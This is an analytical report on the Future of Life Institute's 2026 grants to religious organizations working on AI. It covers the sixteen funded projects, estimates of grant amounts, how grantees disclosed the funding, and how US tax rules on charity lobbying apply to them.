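Among other funders of work on religion and AI, the closest comparison is the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana. Its Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awarded rapid response grants in 2026 to 12 organizations from more than 160 applicants, a success rate of about 7%, according to Heinzekehr's *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI rapid response grants*.

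The program was even faster than FLI's. The university offered $100,000 per project for work running from April to September 2026, according to *Fellowships & Grants*, the funding page of its Institute for Ethics and the Common Good. Heinzekehr puts the total at more than $800,000, which suggests that some of the 12 recipients got less than the full $100,000.

All 12 recipients worked within an explicitly Christian framework called DELTA, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. The Institute for Ethics and the Common Good's *DELTA* bases dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, and embodiment on the Incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus. A Muslim or Jewish organization would find that hard to adopt, and the recipients all appear to be Christian. Seven are schools, and the others include the National Association of Evangelicals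 and the Center for Christianity & Public Life, which is developing an AI "confessional" and catechism.

FLI was open to applicants of any religion but wanted each to arrive at some prohibition. Notre Dame asked its grantees for more theological agreement but left them freer to decide what to reject. They could start from the DELTA principles and argue for or against a moratorium on superintelligence.

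Lilly Endowment, a private foundation, gave Notre Dame $50.8 million for DELTA in December 2025, about 34 times the most FLI planned to spend on its religious projects program. A Christian organization in the United States that disliked FLI's terms had at least one well-funded alternative, but groups of other faiths or in other countries could not rely on it.

The John Templeton Foundation, which has long funded research on science and religion, has supported projects with and without a set framework. Its £1.6 million grant to the University of Oxford pays for *God and the Machine*, a three-year study beginning in December 2026. The project will test how language models interact with theological texts and examine how AI is changing people's desires, knowledge and political loyalties. The researchers want to get beyond a "false binary" of utopian hope and dystopian fear. They assume, among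 other things, that language models differ in kind from human readers, but the announcement mentions no position that Templeton wanted them to take.

Templeton's $2.04 million grant to Notre Dame does come with a framework. Heinzekehr's *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good*, published in November 2026, describes a three-year plan to help more than 50 faculty members develop courses on human flourishing in the age of AI. The courses must be based on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character, and emphasize the DELTA principles. Those principles come from Notre Dame, so the grant is weak evidence that Templeton prefers them.

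A separate foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, supports a project even closer to FLI's interests. Its *Cultivating and Communicating Deeper Exchanges Between Religion and Technology* lists $259,662 for David Zvi Kalman, who wrote FLI's Jewish guest essay, to continue a podcast and finish a book on Jewish thought and technology. The grant runs from December 2025 to June 2027, about seven months longer than the year in which FLI wanted to see results. One of the podcast's sample questions is "Does AI deserve rights?" The Vatican working group had already answered no in the appeal that FLI gave applicants as an example.

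## The sixteen funded projects and what they have produced

FLI has published a one- or two-sentence summary of each of the sixteen projects, but no grant amounts and few names. Only five summaries include the name of a group or initiative that a reader could look up: The Gospel Coalition, New Polity, Wheaton College, Organized Intelligence and the African Faith & AI Initiative. The table is based on the summaries on FLI's program page as of 23 May 2026.

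| Tradition | Region | What the organizers plan | Named group or initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian (Presbyterian and others) | United States | Media resources and monthly online sessions for clergy, theologians and congregations | None |
| Christian (evangelical) | United States | Podcast, fellows' retreat, women's conference and training for ministry leaders | The Gospel Coalition |
| Christian (evangelical) | United States | Curriculum for pastors on the dangers of social AI | Wheaton College |
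| Christian (evangelical) | United States | Small-group sessions and a media presence on AI's abilities and risks | None |
| Christian (evangelical) | Worldwide | Discussions among evangelical leaders, and moral guidance for the movement | None |
| Christian (Catholic) | United States | Event for Catholics opposed to "inhuman powerful AI" | New Polity |
| Christian (Catholic) | Europe | Help for Catholic leaders in understanding AI | None |
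| Christian (Eastern Orthodox) | Mainly eastern Europe | Study by scholars from five churches of AI's impact on persons, children and family | None |
| Christian (Orthodox) | Not stated | Orthodox perspective on AI, with education for the faithful | None |
| Christian (Latter-day Saint) | Utah | Conference, "Magna Carta of AI" and Multifaith AI Council | Organized Intelligence |
| Christian (network of about 350 churches) | More than 120 countries | Red lines for AI, and guidance for global AI governance | None |
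| Muslim | Pakistan | Ethical guidance that combines Islamic and technological knowledge | None |
| Muslim | Middle East and North Africa | Declaration on Islamic principles for AI, and education for religious leaders | None |
| Christian and Muslim | Africa | Training for religious leaders to respond to AI in their own settings | African Faith & AI Initiative |
| Hindu | India | Visions of a pro-human future, moral boundaries and a consensus statement | None |
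| Jewish (Reform) | Not stated | Education for rabbis, work on social justice and politics, and interfaith partnerships | None |

Eleven of the projects are Christian, two are Muslim, one is Christian and Muslim, one is Hindu and one is Jewish. The Christian total includes the Latter-day Saints, whom some other churches do not recognize as Christian.

FLI says the winners represent "most major world religions", which is fair, but Buddhism is a large omission. It has hundreds of millions of followers, and FLI had already published a Buddhist essay as part of its religions project. Sikhs and followers of traditional Chinese and African religions are also missing.

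Six of the sixteen projects come from Christian groups in the United States. That makes sense if FLI wants to influence the country where most leading AI companies are based. It fits less well with FLI's complaint that strategic discussions of AI leave out the world's religious majority. No project focuses on Latin America, which has more Catholics than any other region, or on China, the other main center of AI development. The Chinese government restricts religious organizing, so a foreign grant for work there might have put the recipients at risk.

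FLI has not published a list of applicants, and the balance may reflect who applied more than what the reviewers preferred. The requirement to write in English probably favored American groups.

### How much the grants are worth

The call offered up to $1.5 million in total, with a minimum grant of $30,000. The sixteen groups should therefore have received between $480,000 and $1.5 million altogether. If FLI spent the full amount, the average grant was about $94,000.

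No more than three groups can have received the $300,000 maximum. Three grants of that size and thirteen of $30,000 would total $1.29 million, while four of that size and twelve of $30,000 would total $1.56 million.

FLI expected most applicants to request at least $100,000. Sixteen grants of that size would have cost $1.6 million, so unless FLI exceeded its ceiling, some groups received less. They may have asked for less, or FLI may have cut their budgets to fund more projects. With the average grant of $94,000, a group could employ one coordinator for a year and hold a few events, but it could not run a national campaign.

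FLI publishes the amounts of some grants on separate pages. One of these pages, Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026), lists $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, the Latter-day Saint initiative in the table. FLI published that page on 17 July 2026, about eight months after the initiative's first conference, so it may still publish figures for the other groups.

However, the $174,000 is probably from an earlier award. FLI's *2025 Grants*, a page of awards made outside the religious projects program, also lists support for the initiative. FLI's description of the $174,000 grant resembles that entry and doesn't mention the council or the "Magna Carta" that the initiative's organizers now plan. If so, Faith Matters, the non-profit behind Organized Intelligence, has received FLI money at least twice, and the size of its second grant is unknown.

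### What the groups plan to do

Teaching is the most common activity. Nine groups plan to train, inform or educate religious leaders or ordinary believers. A tenth group, which works with the worldwide evangelical movement, wants to hold "critical discussions" among the movement's leaders, which is close to teaching.

Four projects should each produce a statement of principles: the Islamic declaration, the Indian consensus statement, the church network's red lines and the "Magna Carta of AI". Three groups plan conferences or similar events, and three plan podcasts or other media. The Gospel Coalition is in both categories because it plans a podcast and two events, along with training sessions. Research is less common, and the clearest example is the study by Eastern Orthodox scholars from the Ecumenical Patriarchate and the Serbian, Romanian, Bulgarian and Polish churches.

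Few of the groups plan to organize ordinary believers, although FLI had offered to pay for that. New Polity comes closest with its plan to "unite Catholics" against a certain kind of AI.

Only the network of 350 churches explicitly aims to change how the world governs AI. The Reform Jewish group also wants to look into "political education opportunities". On a broader definition of public policy, the Islamic declaration, the Indian statement, the "Magna Carta" and New Polity's event could also count, bringing the total to six. The other ten groups mainly want their own members to understand AI or use it well.

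None of the summaries mentions superintelligence, AGI, human extinction or a moratorium. The Presbyterian group will cover "existential questions", which could mean extinction or the purpose of life. These omissions are surprising for a program with "the AGI race" in its title. They suggest that many applicants chose the call's themes about more familiar problems, though a summary of one or two sentences leaves out most of an eight-page proposal. For example, FLI required every applicant to name red lines, but only the church network's summary uses the term.

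By early December the groups had had at most about seven months to work. Most of them could not reasonably have finished by then.

### New Polity's conference

New Polity, a Catholic publisher of a magazine and podcasts, is one of the easiest grantees to follow because it openly advertises FLI's support. According to FLI's summary, New Polity planned to hold a "landmark event in the US capital" to celebrate Pope Leo's encyclical, whose title translates as "Magnificent Humanity".

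The plan has since changed twice. New Polity's podcast notice, *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance*, announced the event for October in Steubenville, Ohio. The Institute for Family Studies' copy of the notice, also titled *The Anti-Chatbot Alliance* (2026), is dated 17 June. By 21 November, New Polity had changed its own copy to say that the event would take place "next spring in Pittsburgh", but had left in the line promising tickets in July.

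If New Polity holds the conference in spring 2027, it will come about a year after the award, at the end of the period in which FLI wanted results. The new location may matter more than the delay. Members of Congress and their staff could easily have attended an event in Washington, but few will travel to Pittsburgh. But a regional conference may suit New Polity if it mainly wants to bring Catholics together. It has not publicly explained either change.

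Marc Barnes, one of New Polity's editors, recorded the podcast, subtitled *New Polity Goes to Washington*, at an FLI event in Washington that was separate from the conference. This was probably not the June gathering on the encyclical that Vish and Khan attended, because that gathering took place in the week before 29 June and the podcast was out by the 17th.

Barnes asked the guests about their work and how they could form an "anti-chatbot alliance". The guests included Lily Abadal, who studies virtue ethics at the University of South Florida, and Michael Toscano, who directs a technology program at the Institute for Family Studies. FLI may fund Toscano's employer as well. FLI's 2025 grants include one for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that works on marriage, parenting and child well-being, a description that closely fits the Institute for Family Studies.

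In a debate with Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, Barnes called Catholic chatbots "objectively evil", which is a different position from opposing superintelligence. Barnes argued that they produce statements about the faith by probability, that their answers are irresponsible, and that they offer fake conversations with something that isn't a person. Sanders replied that Catholics should embrace the technology and that the Vatican was open to the creation of a true artificial intelligence.

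Barnes's reasons apply to a weak chatbot as much as to a powerful one, so New Polity is stricter than FLI about ordinary products. New Polity's "AI Declaration" is closer to FLI's views. It warns that AI could concentrate power in a few hands and create the illusion that humanity should be "surpassed and replaced".

New Polity has also attacked effective altruism in a podcast series called *The Politics of AI*, apparently after it won the grant. Barnes and Alex Denley, another editor, start from the *ordo amoris*, or order of love, the Christian idea that people have stronger duties to those close to them. They say that effective altruists flatten this order by caring equally about everyone, including people who don't yet exist, so that future humanity comes to outweigh the living. They argue that someone who accepts this will both want to build superintelligence quickly for the sake of the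 future and warn that it could destroy everyone.

This may explain how some people came to work on both AI safety and AI development, but it is a weak objection to worrying about extinction. Parents can fear a technology that might kill their children without having a theory about future generations. Winning the grant evidently did not stop the two editors from criticizing AI safety, the field in which FLI works. In another episode, *Effective Altruism Makes You a Bad Person*, they call effective altruism the field's guiding ethic.

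The Summer 2026 issue of New Polity's magazine was also about AI. Mars Hill Audio's list of its essays includes one by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek on the pope and one by Abadal on refusing AI-written homilies. Neither Mars Hill Audio nor New Polity connects the issue to FLI's money, so it should not count as a result of the grant. New Polity was already publishing on technology and might well have produced the issue anyway.

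### The Gospel Coalition's podcast and events

For its project, The Gospel Coalition plans to cover "theologically sound use of AI" in a podcast called *Silicon Spiritualities*, at its women's conference and in training sessions for ministry leaders. It will also discuss the subject at the annual retreat for fellows of its Keller Center, which works on how to defend Christian belief in modern culture.

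Building on existing activities suited FLI's preference for quick results, but it makes the grant's effect hard to isolate. A large evangelical website like The Gospel Coalition would probably have discussed AI in 2026 without outside money, and FLI doesn't specify in its summary which episodes and sessions the group added because of the grant.

The emphasis on using AI is also quite different from campaigning against the AGI race. A pastor could attend a training session on whether to write sermons with a chatbot and never hear about superintelligence. The Gospel Coalition's acceptance of the money still became controversial in September 2026.

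FLI states on its *2025 Grants* page that it does not exercise editorial control over the reporting of another media project, "Unmasking AI", which investigates big technology companies. The summaries for The Gospel Coalition and New Polity have no such sentence. FLI may have given both groups the same freedom, but a short line in each summary would have made that clear to their audiences.

### Organized Intelligence in Utah

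The earlier grant to Organized Intelligence gives a better idea of what FLI's money can produce, because the group has already held a large conference, its first, in Salt Lake City on 4 and 5 November 2025. TechBuzz News (2025) reports that Medlir Mema and Zach Davis organized it and that it met in the Church Office Building, part of the headquarters of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

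The program in Faith Matters' *Join us for Organized Intelligence* included a keynote by Gerrit W. Gong, a member of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, the second-highest governing body of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also included a lecture by FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, and remarks by Margaret Busse, who ran the Utah Department of Commerce, which houses the state's office for AI policy. The organizers therefore had access to both church leaders and state regulators.

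The ticket page for Faith Matters' event, *Organized Intelligence*, shows "873 Went". This may be the number of people who registered, and fewer may have attended. Even so, it is a large turnout for a new initiative. If the whole $174,000 had gone to the conference, FLI would have paid about $200 for each of the 873, but the grant supported the initiative as a whole, so the real figure is probably lower. TechBuzz News lists eleven supporters, including FLI, Utah Valley University and the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank.

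When it announced the initiative, Faith Matters asked what the most pressing dangers of advanced AI were and how unchecked development might lead to "loss of human agency".

Gong spoke about the subject in more religious terms. Richardson reports in *Elder Gerrit W. Gong* that the apostle defined true intelligence as "light and truth", which nobody can manufacture. He said that technology can bless humanity but must never replace divine inspiration, moral agency or a believer's covenant with Jesus Christ. Like The Gospel Coalition, he was mainly concerned with AI's place in a believer's life. Latter-day Saints who agree with him could support or oppose a moratorium on superintelligence.

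Faith Matters also promised the first national survey of Latter-day Saint attitudes toward AI. Repeating the survey in a few years could show whether opinion in the church has changed.

With the new grant, the organizers plan a conference on "AI for Human Flourishing" and a council that includes other faiths. This is a change of direction for the initiative, which presented its first conference as "Latter-day Saint Perspectives on AI". A council with members from several religions could represent more people to the state government, but its members may find it harder to agree on anything specific.

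The organizers also want to "work towards" a "Magna Carta of AI". The Magna Carta of 1215 limited the English king's power, so the name suggests a charter that would limit the power of AI companies or of governments that use AI. The organizers promise only to work towards it, which they could do without finishing a text.

### The churches' red lines and other statements

The network of about 350 churches may have the greatest reach of the sixteen. FLI does not name it, but the description closely fits the World Council of Churches, which has around 350 member churches in more than 120 countries. Most of these members are whole denominations, such as national Lutheran, Anglican and Orthodox churches, with hundreds of millions of believers in total. If FLI meant a network of 350 single congregations, the project would reach far fewer people.

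Red lines that so many denominations adopted would carry more weight than the evangelical letter to President Trump, which 32 people signed in their own names. They would also be harder to write. The World Council of Churches decides by consensus, and its full assembly meets only about once every eight years, though a smaller committee governs in between. Its leaders could publish red lines within a year as a staff document or committee statement, but a text that each member church had debated and approved would take much longer.

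The network also wants to "democratise" the benefits of AI. Churches in poorer countries may care as much about access to useful AI as about stopping dangerous systems, and a joint text would have to address both concerns.

Neither Hinduism nor Sunni Islam has a central authority that can adopt a position for all its followers, so the weight of the statements from the Islamic scholars and the Indian group will depend on who signs them. The Indian group wants to reflect both Hinduism and "Indian spirituality more broadly", which could include Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, who might object to a Hindu-led statement on their behalf.

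### Courses for congregations and pastors

FLI's most complete religious teaching project came from its earlier *Multistakeholder Engagement* program. AI and Faith, a network of technologists and religious scholars, worked with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in California, to produce one course for Christians and another for Muslims. IST wanted the courses to help members of religious communities "join public discourse" on how society should use AI.

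Both courses are free and have five units, each combining technical basics with religious discussion. According to *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, by AI and Faith and IST, Muslim groups get a handbook, a guide for the discussion leader and slides. Christian groups get a study guide, a moderator's guide and videos that approach ethical questions through Scripture. The designers recommend one to two hours per unit for Christian groups and one and a half to two for Muslim groups, so the whole course takes five to ten hours.

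Any member willing to lead the discussions can run the course, even if they are not a cleric or a programmer. They can hold it as a weekly class before or after services or over a single weekend. This makes the course practical for small congregations, but also means the quality of the technical teaching will vary.

The fifth unit shows how the designers want people to respond to the risks of AI. Participants choose particular issues in society, ethics or daily life and decide together how to apply what they learned in the first four units. The designers tell them that members of a group "may (and likely will!) take different approaches", then encourage them to discuss AI at home, in their local community and "at the public and policy level".

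One family might keep companion chatbots away from its children, for example, while another participant might write to a legislator about superintelligence. The designers want participants to enter policy debates but let them choose their own positions. The course can still influence them through its examples and readings, so anyone assessing it for bias should look closely at the first four units.

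AI and Faith and IST tested the materials with eight local partners and name seven of them. Four appear to be Christian and three are Muslim, including Zaytuna College in Berkeley. Six of the seven are in California and the other is in Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle. Several are close to the offices of large technology companies, so their members probably include more engineers than most congregations. The designers used feedback from these groups to set the length of the units, so a rural church or mosque might need more time for the technical parts.

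Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, is writing a course to teach pastors about the "spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI", meaning chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or counselors. Pastors often hear about loneliness and family trouble before anyone else, so they could use the course immediately, whatever they think of superintelligence.

The earlier courses give a rough idea of how long this takes. Applications for the program that funded them closed in February 2025, and AI and Faith and IST were still updating the website in November 2026, 21 months later. If Wheaton needed as long after its deadline of February 2026, its course would be ready in November 2027. The course may well be ready sooner, since it covers one subject and one religious tradition. Wheaton could also show results within FLI's year by testing a first version with a small group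 of pastors.

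## Disclosing a grant and keeping within the lobbying rules

On 16 September 2026, WORLD reported that The Gospel Coalition had confirmed a grant from FLI, which the headline called an "anti-AI nonprofit". FLI had named The Gospel Coalition on its program page almost four months before the report, but few readers of an evangelical website would have had reason to look there.

The Gospel Coalition was less forthcoming on its own pages. *Give to TGC's AI Initiative* asks supporters to help pay for *Silicon Spiritualities*, the podcast in FLI's summary, as well as a book, an online course and a series of articles. Neither that page nor *Introducing Silicon Spiritualities*, which also asks for donations, mentions an outside funder. The first page is undated and may be older than the award. But the podcast was still new in summer 2026, when The Gospel Coalition promoted it in an interview with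 its host, Christopher Watkin, and offered course members an early copy of the book on 12 August. The notes to that interview don't mention FLI either.

The Gospel Coalition may have told its supporters about the grant in some other way. But people deciding whether to donate to a podcast would probably want to know that FLI had already given at least $30,000, the smallest grant it offered, for the podcast and related events. Neither FLI's program page nor The Gospel Coalition's appeal gives the actual amount.

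WORLD's label is also too broad, since FLI supports AI that people can use as a tool. If The Gospel Coalition had told readers about FLI's funding in the spring, it could have described FLI's position accurately and explained where the two agreed.

### Editorial independence at The Gospel Coalition

Little in the podcast suggests that FLI shaped its conclusions. Watkin said he would hate listeners to think that "all we're doing is dumping on AI". He praised the use of AI in Bible translation and wanted Christians to avoid both the "doomers" and the "boomers".

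In an episode on churches' use of AI, Watkin spoke with Michael Graham, who runs the program of The Gospel Coalition's Keller Center. Graham suggested that Christians test a use of AI by asking whether it replaces a relationship, whether it spares them drudgery or takes over work that people are meant to do, and whether it imitates qualities people share with God, such as mercy, or qualities that belong to God alone, such as knowing everything. He thought that about 90% of the uses that passed these tests were probably fine. He also told listeners that God remains in charge of history whether AI turns out well or badly, which is closer to reassurance than to FLI's sense of emergency.

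Some of the material overlaps with FLI's call. FLI invited applicants to respond to the wish to create an AI god, and Watkin argues that AI companies are telling a rival gospel, in which technology saves people from their limits. But evangelicals preached against idols long before FLI existed, and in 2025 The Gospel Coalition had already tested how AI models answer basic questions about Christianity.

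This is weak evidence either way. A funder can influence which subjects a group takes up without changing its conclusions, and nobody can detect that influence from a finished episode. Listeners would learn more from a written statement on editorial control, like the one FLI published for "Unmasking AI".

### How other religious bodies disclose outside money

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, gives a much fuller account, listing the amounts, dates and uses of two technology grants in its answers to common questions. It received $24,000 from the Charles Koch Foundation on 15 April 2019 for two meetings to write and launch a statement of principles on AI. It received $50,000 from Facebook on 13 October 2020 for a research project on free speech and religious freedom online, including books, travel, a newsletter and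 a podcast.

This much detail lets readers see that Facebook had an obvious interest in what a Baptist agency thought about speech on social media. They can also see that the ERLC planned to spend the rest of Facebook's money on a 2024 research gathering for a book on Baptist social ethics in general, a broader subject than the original one. The ERLC also says that its work on AI helped Southern Baptists when they adopted their 2023 resolution on the technology, so readers can connect a fairly small grant to a position the whole denomination later took.

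The account is incomplete, though. The drafting meeting for the AI statement was in the fall of 2018, months before the Koch money arrived, and the ERLC doesn't say when the foundation agreed to pay or whether either funder could comment on drafts. It also seems to have written or updated the page around the start of 2024, more than three years after Facebook paid.

A one-line credit at the time is less work and reaches more of the audience. When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and AI and Faith launched their courses for Christians and Muslims, IST named FLI and the grant program in the announcement, and AI and Faith published the same sentence on its own site. Sinai and Synapses' *Belief in the Future*, a podcast on religion and technology, credits the Templeton World Charity Foundation in its episode notes. This seems to be the podcast covered by David Zvi Kalman's grant.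 The foundation publishes that grant's amount, dates and responsible institution, so a listener who notices the credit can quickly look them up.

An organization that doesn't discuss a grant publicly may have to explain it at an awkward moment. *Christianity Today*, an evangelical magazine, faced questions about money from the Hewlett Foundation while it was rejecting a buyout offer from a conservative publisher. The magazine's interim chief executive, Thomas Addington, said the grant was specifically for its work on public theology, according to ChurchLeaders' *Christianity Today Nixes Buyout Offer From Canon Press*.

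It is worse to discover a basic disagreement after taking the money. In July 2025 Baylor, a private Baptist university in Texas, returned $643,401 that a foundation had given it to study LGBTQ inclusion in churches. According to The Christian Post's *Baylor cites sexual ethics code in returning $643K LGBTQ+ grant* (2025), the university cited its code on sexual ethics, and the foundation publicly attacked Baylor's leaders. Baylor could have compared the project with its code before accepting the grant.

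### A procedure for accepting a grant

These cases suggest four steps for a religious body that is considering money from FLI or a similar funder:

1. **Read the funder's positions before applying.** For FLI, these are *Our Position on AI* and the Statement on Superintelligence. The governing board should decide whether it could defend the grant in front of its own members, and should write down where it disagrees with the funder.
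2. **Settle editorial control in writing.** The agreement should leave the choice of speakers, topics and conclusions to the grantee and rule out approval by the funder before publication. Because FLI has discretion over payments after the first year, the agreement should also say that it won't withhold them over a difference of opinion. A group that has offered red lines in its proposal should make sure it can revise them after consulting its members.
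3. **Tell members before the work begins.** The notice belongs wherever people will come across the project, such as episode notes, course handouts, event programs and appeals for donations.
4. **Publish the amount, the dates and the purpose.** A permanent page is best, and the group should update it if the money goes to something else.

The notice can be short. The church network in the earlier budget example might write: "The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, gave us $120,000 for this year's training of pastors. We do not need its approval for our materials."

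US law requires little of this. Charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly, and churches don't have to file the annual return that most other charities send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). FLI does have to list its larger US grants in its own return, but the return for 2026 is not due until May 2027, or November with an extension, when most of the one-year projects will be over or nearly over. If FLI pays through a donor-advised fund, the grant may appear only in the return of the charity that runs the fund.

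### What counts as lobbying

In the call, the Future of Life Institute bars grantees from using its money for lobbying "as defined in US law", but does not explain the definition, and US law has several. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires professional lobbyists to register, covers many contacts with the White House and federal agencies as well as with Congress. FLI more likely means the tax rules for charities, because a charity that earmarks a grant for lobbying generally has to count the money as its own lobbying spending.

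The tax rules deal with legislation, which includes ballot measures and bills in Congress, state legislatures and local councils. It does not include presidential orders, agency regulations or court cases. The IRS also treats foreign laws as legislation, so FLI's grantee in Pakistan could not use the money to urge parliament to pass a particular AI bill.

Direct lobbying means telling legislators or their staff one's view on specific legislation. Telling other officials who help to write the legislation also counts if the main purpose is to influence it. Grassroots lobbying is aimed at the public and has three elements:

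1. The message refers to specific legislation.
2. It reflects a view on that legislation.
3. It encourages people to act, for example by asking them to contact a legislator, giving a legislator's phone number or supplying a petition to sign.

If any of the three is missing, the message is usually not grassroots lobbying. A stricter rule applies to paid mass media advertisements that run in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill.

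A proposal can count as specific legislation before anyone has introduced a bill. If a Christian charity in Ohio describes New York's RAISE Act in its newsletter and says that Ohio should pass a similar law, it has taken a position on specific legislation, which meets the first two elements of grassroots lobbying. Adding "Call your state senator" would make the article grassroots lobbying.

The exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research allows a group to reach a firm conclusion for or against a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The group can send the study to legislators as well as the public, but it can't distribute it only to people on one side or directly ask readers to contact legislators.

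A seminary could therefore use FLI's money for a study that gives the best arguments for and against federal preemption and then recommends that Congress reject it. A one-page flyer with only the arguments against would not qualify. If the seminary mails the study out a few months later with a request to call Congress, it may have to count part of the study's original cost as grassroots lobbying.

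### Why churches cannot choose the fixed limits

Grantees can't use FLI's grant for lobbying, but they can lobby with other money, within the limits of US tax law. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and no statute defines "substantial". In 1955 a federal appeals court ruled that a group's political activity, which took less than 5% of its time and effort, was not substantial. In 1972 another appeals court refused to rely on percentages and upheld the IRS's decision to revoke the tax exemption of Christian Echoes National Ministry, a religious broadcaster.

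Since 1976 most charities have been able to avoid this uncertainty by filing a short form and accepting fixed limits on lobbying spending, but churches, conventions of churches and closely affiliated bodies don't have that option. Congress left them out largely because church groups asked it to. The groups believed the First Amendment protected their right to speak on legislation, and they feared that accepting a limit would concede that Congress could set one.

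The exclusion protects a principle but puts churches at a practical disadvantage. A church has no fixed limit to budget against, and its volunteers' time can count toward the total, whereas a charity under the fixed limits counts only what it spends. Churches also can't rely on the detailed definition of grassroots lobbying that comes with those limits. Under the older rule, a church may be lobbying if it urges people to support or oppose a bill, even if it never asks them to contact anyone. FLI doesn't say which definition it means, so a church that wants to be safe should not use the grant to take sides on a bill, except perhaps in a balanced study.

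### A worked limit

If a religious charity that is not a church spends $600,000 a year on its charitable purposes and has chosen the fixed limits, it can spend up to $115,000 a year on lobbying, which is 20% of the first $500,000 plus 15% of the remaining $100,000.

| Part of annual spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Remaining $100,000 | 15% | $15,000 |
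| Total: $600,000 | | $115,000 |

The charity can spend only a quarter of the $115,000 total, or $28,750, on grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public. It can spend the rest, or the full $115,000, on direct lobbying. If it spends too much, it owes a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if its spending averages more than 50% over the limit across four years. For larger charities the rates fall to 10% and then 5%, and no charity can spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying under this system.

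None of the $115,000 that the charity may spend on lobbying can come from FLI. But if $100,000 of the charity's total spending came from an FLI grant, that grant raised the lobbying limit from $100,000 to $115,000. A charity that used to pay a coordinator from general donations could also pay the salary from its FLI grant and spend the donations on lobbying, within the limit.

A grantee therefore needs to record staff time. The coordinator in the earlier budget example earns $60,000 a year, or about $29 an hour. If the coordinator spends two working days on a letter to Congress about a bill, the network has to pay about $460 of that salary from another source.

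### Four activities under the rules

The table applies the tax rules to four things that a religious group might do about AI.

| Activity | Is it lobbying? | Can FLI's money pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A sermon on red lines | No, if the preacher leaves out specific legislation | Yes |
| A declaration of principles | No, if it takes no position on specific legislation | Yes |
| A letter to Congress against a named preemption bill | Yes, direct lobbying | No |
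| A request that members call Congress about the bill | Yes | No |

A pastor who preaches that nobody should build machines beyond human control is not lobbying, even if the congregation thinks of a bill in the news. Naming the bill and asking everyone to call their senators is lobbying. A sermon that condemns the bill but asks for no action is harder to classify. It falls outside the three-part definition, but a church could still have to count it as lobbying under the older rule.

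The 2019 evangelical statement on AI is a good example of a declaration of principles. Christianity Today (2019) reported that it had twelve articles, each with biblical affirmations and denials about human nature and its implications for AI. The ERLC used some of the Koch money to help distribute the statement to members of Congress. Distributing it would not by itself be lobbying, because a text on general principles neither supports nor opposes a bill. A staff member who handed it over and asked for a vote against a particular bill would have been lobbying.

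A declaration that demands a 15-year moratorium on superintelligence could count as a specific legislative proposal if the group means that Congress should enact one, and sending it to legislators would then be risky. A general call for an international treaty, such as the Vatican working group's, is safer because a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation only after the United States has begun to negotiate it.

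The 43 faith leaders' letter to Congress against federal preemption was clearly direct lobbying, whoever paid for it. The evangelical letter to President Trump was different because its main request was for an advisory council, which a president can set up without Congress. Under the tax rules, FLI could pay for a similar letter, but not for one requesting that the president veto a named bill.

For a charity under the fixed limits, asking its own members to call Congress counts as direct lobbying, so the charity can spend more on this than on the same appeal to the general public. FLI's ban covers both kinds of appeal. When only one well-known AI bill is up for a vote, a group would be unwise to try to stay within the rules by asking members to tell Congress that they "care about AI" without mentioning the bill, since everyone would understand what the group meant.

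### What grantees can still do

The ban still allows much political persuasion. FLI says it might support "policy efforts" and offers to pay for tools that "facilitate widespread activism". It also suggests that religious groups could hold AI companies accountable and protect workers' dignity through public policy.

A network of churches could use FLI's money to poll its members on superintelligence and publish the results while Congress is debating AI. It could also train hundreds of pastors to preach on red lines, press a federal agency for stricter rules, petition AI companies, or run ads against superintelligence that don't mention legislation.

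The network could then use its own money to ask the same pastors to call Congress about a bill. This would be legal if it kept separate accounts, stayed within the tax limits and didn't build the appeal around materials that FLI had paid for. Emailing people a senator's phone number costs very little. Much of the expense of such a campaign goes to finding people, teaching them about the issue and winning their trust, and a grantee can charge all of that to FLI.

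## Whether the program recruits believers to a regulatory agenda

On the program's page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't answer The Dossier's charge of recruitment. FLI says on the page for its wider work with religions that it aims to help religious groups "voice their faith-specific concerns and hopes" about AI and to work with them to resist AI's harms.

The two descriptions are compatible. FLI may help people say what they already believe because it expects their beliefs to support its policies. Whether that deserves the name of recruitment depends on four claims:

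1. FLI has a regulatory agenda.
2. The terms of the grants steer religious groups toward it.
3. The groups would not hold such views without FLI.
4. FLI conceals the funding.

FLI publishes its agenda and advertised the grants, so the argument is mostly about steering and about what the groups believed beforehand.

### The program's place in FLI's agenda

Besides publishing its demands, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spends money on getting laws passed. On 9 February 2026, a week after applications for the religious grants closed, FLI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign called Protect What's Human to push for federal and state AI safety rules. According to FLI's list of 2025 grants, the goal of its grant for the media project "Unmasking AI" is "influencing policy and regulatory changes in AI".

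The religious call contains no sentence that blunt. But in it FLI describes the grants as part of its Outreach Program, which suggests that FLI sees them more as a way to reach people than as support for scholarship. On its religions page, FLI also credits world religions with "unmatched experience and reach in organising communities".

Other advocates also see value in religious support. The Alliance for Secure AI is gathering pastors and theologians into a coalition and tells them, in what may be a draft web page titled *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, that "pulpits reach where policy can't". Campaigners have long sought the support of clergy, and there is nothing improper in asking for it. The objection to FLI has merit only if its money changes what religious groups say or hides who is behind their message.

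### How far the terms steer grantees

Much of the call reads like campaign literature. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants to bring religious groups into "the fight for a positive AI future", and the first expense it suggests is hiring "movement-building and community organization professionals". It also writes of "activating" communities, which means getting them to act, and FLI already had its own views on what needed to be done.

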